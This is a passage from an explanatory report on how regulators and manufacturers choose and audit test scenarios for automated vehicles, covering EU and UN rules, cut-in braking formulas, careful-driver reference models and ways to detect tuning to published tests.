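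Seventeen of the 20 scenarios matched the type of road, the movements and the roadworks in their group. Four scenarios, all with roadworks, ended in a collision straight away, often because the car controlled by the formula hit the cones. Roadworks appeared in only 9 of the 235 reports, so drawing on the reports added a rare condition that a suite of common situations could easily omit. But in one of the four, the language model had added the roadworks by mistake.

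A crash report describes what the reporting vehicle and the other road users did. It may record that the vehicle was turning left, but a new system may wait instead, or arrive at the junction two seconds later. Parashar and Fan report that they couldn't fully reproduce the recorded movements with a fixed driving policy. The reports also reflect where the reporting fleets drive. Intersections account for 91% of the 235 crashes, but this share is partly a result of how the crashes were selected and is of little use for assessing a motorway pilot.

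When a report had too little detail to reconstruct the crash, the language model invented a plausible one. It also replaced crashes irrelevant to the system, such as those where a careless driver hit the automated vehicle from behind. The finished scenarios are therefore closer to new tests on the same themes than to replays of the old crashes.

### What lasts longest

No experiment has compared how well the different parts of a test survive an update. Their order can be inferred from how much each depends on the old version's behaviour. From the shortest-lived to the longest-lived, they are:

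1. Fixed values, such as a cut-in at 28 metres and 15 m/s. They mark the old version's limit, and a change in reaction time, speed or lane can make them too easy or prevent the cut-in. They are still worth a cheap re-run. Recorded images last longer when engineers use them to test a detector, because they stay valid until the cameras change.
2. Causes of failure, such as a car blocking the route while the planner fails to slow down. The conflict with the other car can recur at many speeds and distances, so it survives small updates. The planner's failure to slow down belongs to the old software, and a new planner may fail for another reason.
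3. Parameter ranges, such as cut-ins at 80 to 130 km/h. They come from the traffic and the operational design domain, which most updates leave alone. Engineers have to extend them when the system is released for new roads or gets a sensor with new weaknesses.
4. Pass criteria, such as a safe distance calculated from both cars' speeds. They come from physics, traffic law and the accepted level of risk, so they can stay the same even when the system drives on new roads and needs new ranges. This applies only to criteria that don't contain the old design. A fixed minimum of 20 metres has to change if an update deliberately shortens the following distance to 10, and a comparison with the old version's output becomes useless once that output is no longer the standard to meet.

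## Can one scenario suite be used to approve or compare every vehicle?

A pass criterion based on physics or traffic law can stay the same through many updates, and authorities can apply it to every manufacturer's vehicles. Authorities and consumer testers would often like to run the same scenarios on every vehicle too, because they can then treat manufacturers equally and compare results. They also have to prepare the scenarios only once and can choose them without relying on the manufacturer.

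Common tests matter most where countries accept each other's approvals. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* explains that a 1958 United Nations agreement allows manufacturers to sell automated vehicles from one member country in the others without further checks. If each authority chose its own tests, a manufacturer could seek approval wherever the tests were easiest.

Identical tests can still favour one design. If the suite had only one cut-in, the choice between the earlier examples at 5.5 and 31 metres would decide whether system P or system Q passes. Adding more cut-ins makes the result less arbitrary, but a fixed list always leaves gaps between its values. It also contains only conditions its builders thought of, which may not include a pedestrian in reflective clothing.

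### When manufacturers know the test

Manufacturers who know the scenarios in advance can improve a vehicle in those scenarios and nowhere else. In the best-known case, which was deliberate, Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during those tests.

Manufacturers can tune a car to a test without cheating. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety runs a crash test in which only the outer edge of a car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. In 2016 it repeated the test on the passenger's side with seven small SUVs that had the top rating, and only one did well enough for the same rating.

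Both cases concern conventional cars. The nearest evidence for automated driving is that training DiffusionDrive on Challenger-style scenes improved its results on the Challenger benchmark but not in NeuroNCAP. Engineers could similarly add an official suite's scenarios, or thousands of slight variations on them, to their training data. They might not regard this as tuning, since training on dangerous situations is normal practice.

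Authorities can check whether a vehicle has been tuned to the published tests by comparing its pass rates on those tests and on new ones. If it passes 98% of the published cut-ins but only 80% of new ones drawn from the same parameter ranges, the published result overstates how well it handles cut-ins. A single failure close to a published test is weak evidence of tuning, because the autopilots that Li and colleagues tested sometimes failed an easier version of a test they had passed.

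Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme, has combined a public grid of test points with random checks to assess emergency braking behind other cars. The manufacturer predicts the car's result at every point, and the testers then try ten points chosen at random. If the predicted score for those ten was 9 and the car earns 8.1, Euro NCAP multiplies the whole predicted score by 0.9, so manufacturers gain nothing by predicting results that the car can't deliver. But the grid is the same for every car, so a weakness that appears only on a bend or with someone in unusual clothing has no effect on the score.

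### What EU law fixes for every vehicle

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles such as shuttles and robotaxis. It contains a minimum set of scenarios, including lane changes, turning across traffic, cut-ins, crossing pedestrians and toll stations. Manufacturers have to use each scenario that is relevant to the vehicle's operational design domain, so a shuttle that never leaves a campus doesn't need the toll station scenario.

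For cut-ins, the regulation specifies when a vehicle must avoid a collision. The time to collision is the gap divided by the difference in speed v. The vehicle has to avoid the collision if, when the other vehicle is 30 centimetres into its lane, the time to collision is above

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where β is the strongest braking, ρ the delay before braking begins and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For most vehicles, the regulation assumes 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. For vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, it assumes braking at only 2.4 m/s² in a cut-in, and a τ of 0.12 seconds. Multiplying the time by the speed difference gives the gap in metres:

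| Speed difference | Passengers seated and belted | Passengers standing or unbelted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s (4 m) | 1.32 s (7 m) |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s (13 m) | 2.47 s (27 m) |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s (27 m) | 3.63 s (61 m) |

A robotaxi therefore has to pass a cut-in test at 40 metres and 60 km/h that a shuttle with standing passengers is allowed to fail. Even under this common rule, the scenarios at the limit differ between vehicles. The 0.1-second delay is very short, but the rule applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in, which gives the system time to prepare. The limits apply in all environmental conditions, including rain and darkness.

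Manufacturers can depart from the regulation's numbers if they document their own assumptions, show that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk, and support this with data from vehicles in service. For lane changes and for pedestrians on motorways, the regulation refers to UN Regulation No. 157, the rules for automated lane keeping. For pedestrians and cyclists elsewhere, it sets its own limits and allows testers to use Euro NCAP's scenarios as guidance. For example, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at no more than 5 km/h.

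Beyond the minimum set, manufacturers have to generate scenarios for other reasonably foreseeable critical situations in the design domain, including failures of the vehicle's own components, and document how they did it. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, offers voluntary guidance on this task. It recommends considering how well the scenarios cover the domain, how often they occur and whether they are normal, critical or failure scenarios, but leaves the method to the manufacturer. Birkemeyer and colleagues had pointed out a year earlier that ISO 21448 doesn't specify for legislators which scenario suites are good enough for approval, and this guidance doesn't settle that question either.

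The authority then reads the manufacturer's documents and chooses its own tests. It tests selected functions on a track, observes the vehicle in real traffic, and simulates faults in individual components. It must also test situations that are critical for detection and decision-making, such as hard-to-detect objects, and can go beyond the listed scenarios. Simulation can support these checks but cannot replace the physical tests the regulation prescribes. The authority's tests are therefore partly tailored to the vehicle, but they depend on what the manufacturer has disclosed and how well the assessors understand it.

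*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed tests for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. In one, testers place an object in the car's path at set points, such as behind a curve or within a metre of the start of a ramp, where a sensor's view of the ground changes. These points are the same for every vehicle whose car park has them.

The test object can differ between vehicles because the manufacturer specifies it. Testers use the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If one manufacturer names a crawling baby and another a standing child, both vehicles can pass with the same report, although the second may be unable to detect a baby. The authority can prevent this because it sets the pass criteria and can demand further scenarios, but only if it checks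 the declared object as well as the result.

### A global regulation without a global suite

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle standards adopted the same rules for automated driving systems in two votes, because countries belong to two different agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, the rules are UN Regulation No. 185, which allows countries to recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China are not party to that agreement, but they took part in the other vote, which created Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under a 1998 agreement.

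Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026, although news reports described the rules as adopted. According to a United Nations (2026) notice issued on 30 July, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object by the end of January 2027. The secretary of the UN working party expects it to enter into force that month. The global technical regulation does not apply automatically in any country. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party begins its own process to adopt all or part of it, and that a country that can't adopt it has to notify the forum and give its reasons.

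UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes a "shared method" for validating vehicles, which is not the same as a shared set of tests. According to session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects vehicle regulations, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in service and its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe.

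Authorities can still run their own tests, which the regulation calls confirmatory testing. According to a European Commission proposal of April 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the scenarios for these tests depend on the automated function, its design domain and the scenarios in the safety case. An assessor can choose them based on the system's description and the manufacturer's safety claims. The tests can also be virtual, or take place outside the design domain to check that the system recognises its limits. Under this reading, two vehicles with different safety cases would face different confirmatory tests. The guidance meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently was still a draft when the working party prepared for its session in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

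Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, welcomed the requirement for a safety case but warned that without independent assessment, it could become a paperwork exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether the vehicle is safe. American law makes this more likely, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the road safety agency mostly intervenes after vehicles are released. Consumer Reports therefore asked for tests by the agency, mandatory checks of the system by outside experts, or something equally strong.

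China's representative told the UN working party that the country's national standard builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. A manufacturer could therefore face detailed requirements in China and a more flexible assessment in Europe for the same car.

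### Judging every vehicle against the same careful driver

If the scenarios differ between vehicles, authorities need some other way to apply the same standard. UN Regulation No. 157 provides one, a model of how a careful and competent human driver would respond. Xiao and colleagues used this model as the reference driver when they judged the collisions that their attack generator caused. A collision counts against the system only if the model would have avoided it. The same standard therefore applies whether a scenario comes from a public list or from a search aimed at one vehicle.

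Xiao and colleagues' main reference was the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), which the regulation includes. "Fuzzy" means the model adjusts its braking to the danger instead of switching between no braking and full braking. Suppose a car cuts in with a speed difference of 15 m/s, and the model's reaction time is 0.75 seconds, its comfortable braking 4 m/s² and its hardest braking 6 m/s². The gap shrinks by 11.25 metres while the model reacts. Comfortable braking would then take another 28.1 metres, and the hardest braking 18.75. Comfortable braking is therefore enough if the gap is more than 39.4 metres, and the model brakes as hard as it can if the gap is less than 30 metres. Between those distances, braking increases in proportion to the danger, so at 35 metres the model's initial braking command is 4.9 m/s².

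The gap shrinks during the reaction time, so the model's braking command is already at the full 6 m/s² when the brakes engage. The brakes also need nearly half a second to reach full force, which raises the gap needed to avoid a collision to about 33.5 metres. At 35 metres, the model just avoids the collision.

Now suppose that Q's detector misses the other car for an extra half second, so that Q needs 36.6 metres to avoid a collision instead of 29.1 metres. If the car cuts in at 35 metres, Q collides and the model doesn't, so the collision counts against Q. If the car cuts in at 32 metres, both collide, so the collision doesn't count against Q, even though Q would have avoided it without the detector's mistake. The model therefore sets a minimum standard for approval. Engineers looking for faults should also examine the collisions that don't count against the vehicle.

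The verdict also depends on when the comparison begins. If the model takes over only when the other car starts to cut in, it starts with the speed and position the system had chosen. A system that approached a slow queue in the next lane much too fast would then be excused, because a careful driver starting from the same speed and position could not stop in time either. Starting the replay a few seconds earlier would show that a careful driver would have slowed down before the cut-in.

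Different versions of the careful driver can also reach different verdicts. Xiao and colleagues judged the same 408 collisions with the FSM, a Japanese driver model and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances. These models differ mainly in how quickly and how hard the reference driver brakes:

| Reference | Collisions that the system should have avoided |
|---|---|
| Japanese model | 79.7% |
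| FSM | 88.7% |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 97.1% |
| All three agree that it should have | 73.8% |
| All three agree that it could not | 2.2% |

In the remaining 24%, or about 98 collisions, the verdict depends on the choice of model. An authority would count about 325 failures with the Japanese model and about 396 with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, for the same system in the same runs. The generator had learned to cause collisions that a careful driver could avoid, so the models might disagree more or less often on other scenarios. Still, a common reference makes results comparable only if every authority uses the same model with the same settings.

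The UN rules don't require this. Under them, a system should drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises guidance on this standard that the United Kingdom proposed in May 2026. The manufacturer would explain how it applies the standard, taking national differences into account, and could use a reference driver or a behaviour-based approach. This flexibility is reasonable for systems that drive in very different places, and a model that only brakes is poorly suited to assessing conflicts at roundabouts. But it lets each manufacturer choose its own benchmark, and Xiao and colleagues' results show how much that choice can matter. Consumer Reports asked the American agency to explain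 how it would measure equivalence to a human driver if it adopted the competent and careful driver standard.

### Choosing scenarios from a shared database

Authorities can also store scenarios in a shared database and select those that fit each vehicle's design domain. The British project MUSICC built a prototype of such a catalogue for safety tests. According to Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), users describe the design domain as a search query, and the catalogue identifies the scenarios that fall within it. For a motorway pilot, the query might specify motorways, daylight and speeds up to 130 km/h, which would return cut-ins and leave out tram crossings.

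The project concluded that such simple queries would not support all likely uses. For instance, a list of permitted speeds and a list of permitted weather can't describe a vehicle that drives at 130 km/h when it is dry but only at 80 km/h in heavy rain. The query would either include rain at 130 km/h, which the vehicle never drives in, or leave out rain. A shared vocabulary also helps, because a search for "rain" may miss scenarios labelled "wet road". ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) provides such a vocabulary for roads, weather, lighting and other road users, and connects these conditions to test scenarios, but it doesn't define the tests.

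The UN working party discussed shared scenario catalogues in January 2024. The International Telecommunication Union submitted a catalogue, and France submitted papers on its industrial library, ADScene, and on coordinating scenario libraries, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

How people can use a scenario library depends on whether it stores concrete or logical scenarios. Concrete scenarios make it easy to repeat a test exactly, but manufacturers can learn them. With logical scenarios, each authority can draw new values. However, two authorities that draw different values will get slightly different results for the same vehicle, so they have to record the values they used.

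Selecting by design domain ensures that a vehicle faces only relevant scenarios, but it doesn't target the vehicle's weaknesses. Two motorway pilots with the same domain would receive the same list, even if one has the narrow radar from the earlier example. A library could label each scenario with the triggering conditions it contains and the types of sensor they affect. A tester could then request scenarios with bends for vehicles that rely on radar, and scenarios with low sun for those that rely on cameras. The labels would still only identify scenarios that might expose a weakness in a particular vehicle.

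### Fixed suite, random draws or audited search

After setting a pass criterion, an authority still has to decide who chooses the concrete scenarios and how. It can publish a fixed suite, draw values at random from common logical scenarios, or audit a search that each manufacturer runs for failures in its own system.

A fixed public suite is the cheapest to run and the easiest to repeat. It works well for testing basic abilities that every vehicle in a domain must have, such as stopping for a pedestrian in plain view, because a failure is serious whatever else the vehicle can do. A pass shows that the vehicle can handle those scenarios, but it is weak evidence about other speeds and distances, and becomes weaker once manufacturers have had time to train on the suite.

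Random draws remove most of the benefit of tuning to particular values, because a manufacturer that knows only the ranges has to make the vehicle work throughout them. A pass is stronger evidence when there are more tests. In the earlier example, Q collides in 14% of the cut-ins that the better system R could survive. Twenty random draws from those cut-ins would catch Q at least once about 95% of the time. A vehicle that fails in only 1% of them would pass all 20 draws 82% of the time, and the authority would need about 300 draws to have a 95% chance of catching it. Running 300 tests is feasible in a simulator but hardly on a test track.

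Comparing vehicles takes more tests than detecting a bad one. P fails in 17% of the same cut-ins. If the authority drew separate scenarios for P and Q, it would need about 1,400 for each before a difference of this size exceeded the 95% margin of error. If it tested both on the same scenarios, about 300 would be enough, because the two vehicles fail mostly in the same scenarios. A consumer tester ranking cars should therefore use the same random draws for all of them. Manufacturers may learn the values once the first results are out, so the tester can keep each set secret for one round of testing, then publish it and draw a new set for the next.

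A pass on random draws is evidence about the share of the logical scenario that a vehicle can handle. To estimate how often the vehicle will fail in traffic, the authority has to draw scenarios in proportion to how often they occur in traffic, or correct for the difference with importance sampling. No number of draws can reveal a weakness whose triggering condition is missing from the logical scenario.

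A search by the manufacturer is the best of the three at finding weaknesses in a particular system, because the manufacturer knows the design and can run the system thousands of times. A pass means that a search of a certain size, within certain ranges, found no collision that a careful driver would have avoided, so its value depends on how good the search was. An authority that ranked vehicles by the number of failures found would reward poor testing, because a weak search will find fewer failures than a strong one in the same vehicle.

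To audit the search, the authority needs access to more than the results. EU law lets manufacturers keep their detailed safety analysis in-house as long as they open it for inspection. For simulated results, assessors also have to know what the simulator can't reproduce. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a June 2026 proposal to make manufacturers document the scope and limits of every set of simulation tools under the global regulation. Assessors can then choose some of the closest calls the search found and repeat them on a track. If the simulated car stopped with 2 metres to spare and the real one hits the target, the problem affects the whole search, not just that scenario.

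The authority can also test the search itself, as Birkemeyer and Schaefer tested their suites with faulty versions of a cruise control. It could ask the manufacturer to run the search on a copy of the system with a fault that the assessors chose, such as a detector that loses other cars for half a second. If the search misses such a fault, its failure to find any in the real system is weak evidence that there are none.

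An authority could also run the search itself. Search-based methods that observe only the system's behaviour don't need its source code, so the manufacturer could supply sealed software to run in the authority's simulator. Every system would then face the same logical scenarios, number of runs and reference driver, and the search would still find each system's own worst case. The authority could compare those worst cases in metres or impact speed, as Hauer and colleagues did with their three versions. The main obstacle is that the authority's simulator would have to reproduce each manufacturer's cameras, radars and lidars well enough for the sealed software to react as it does on the road.
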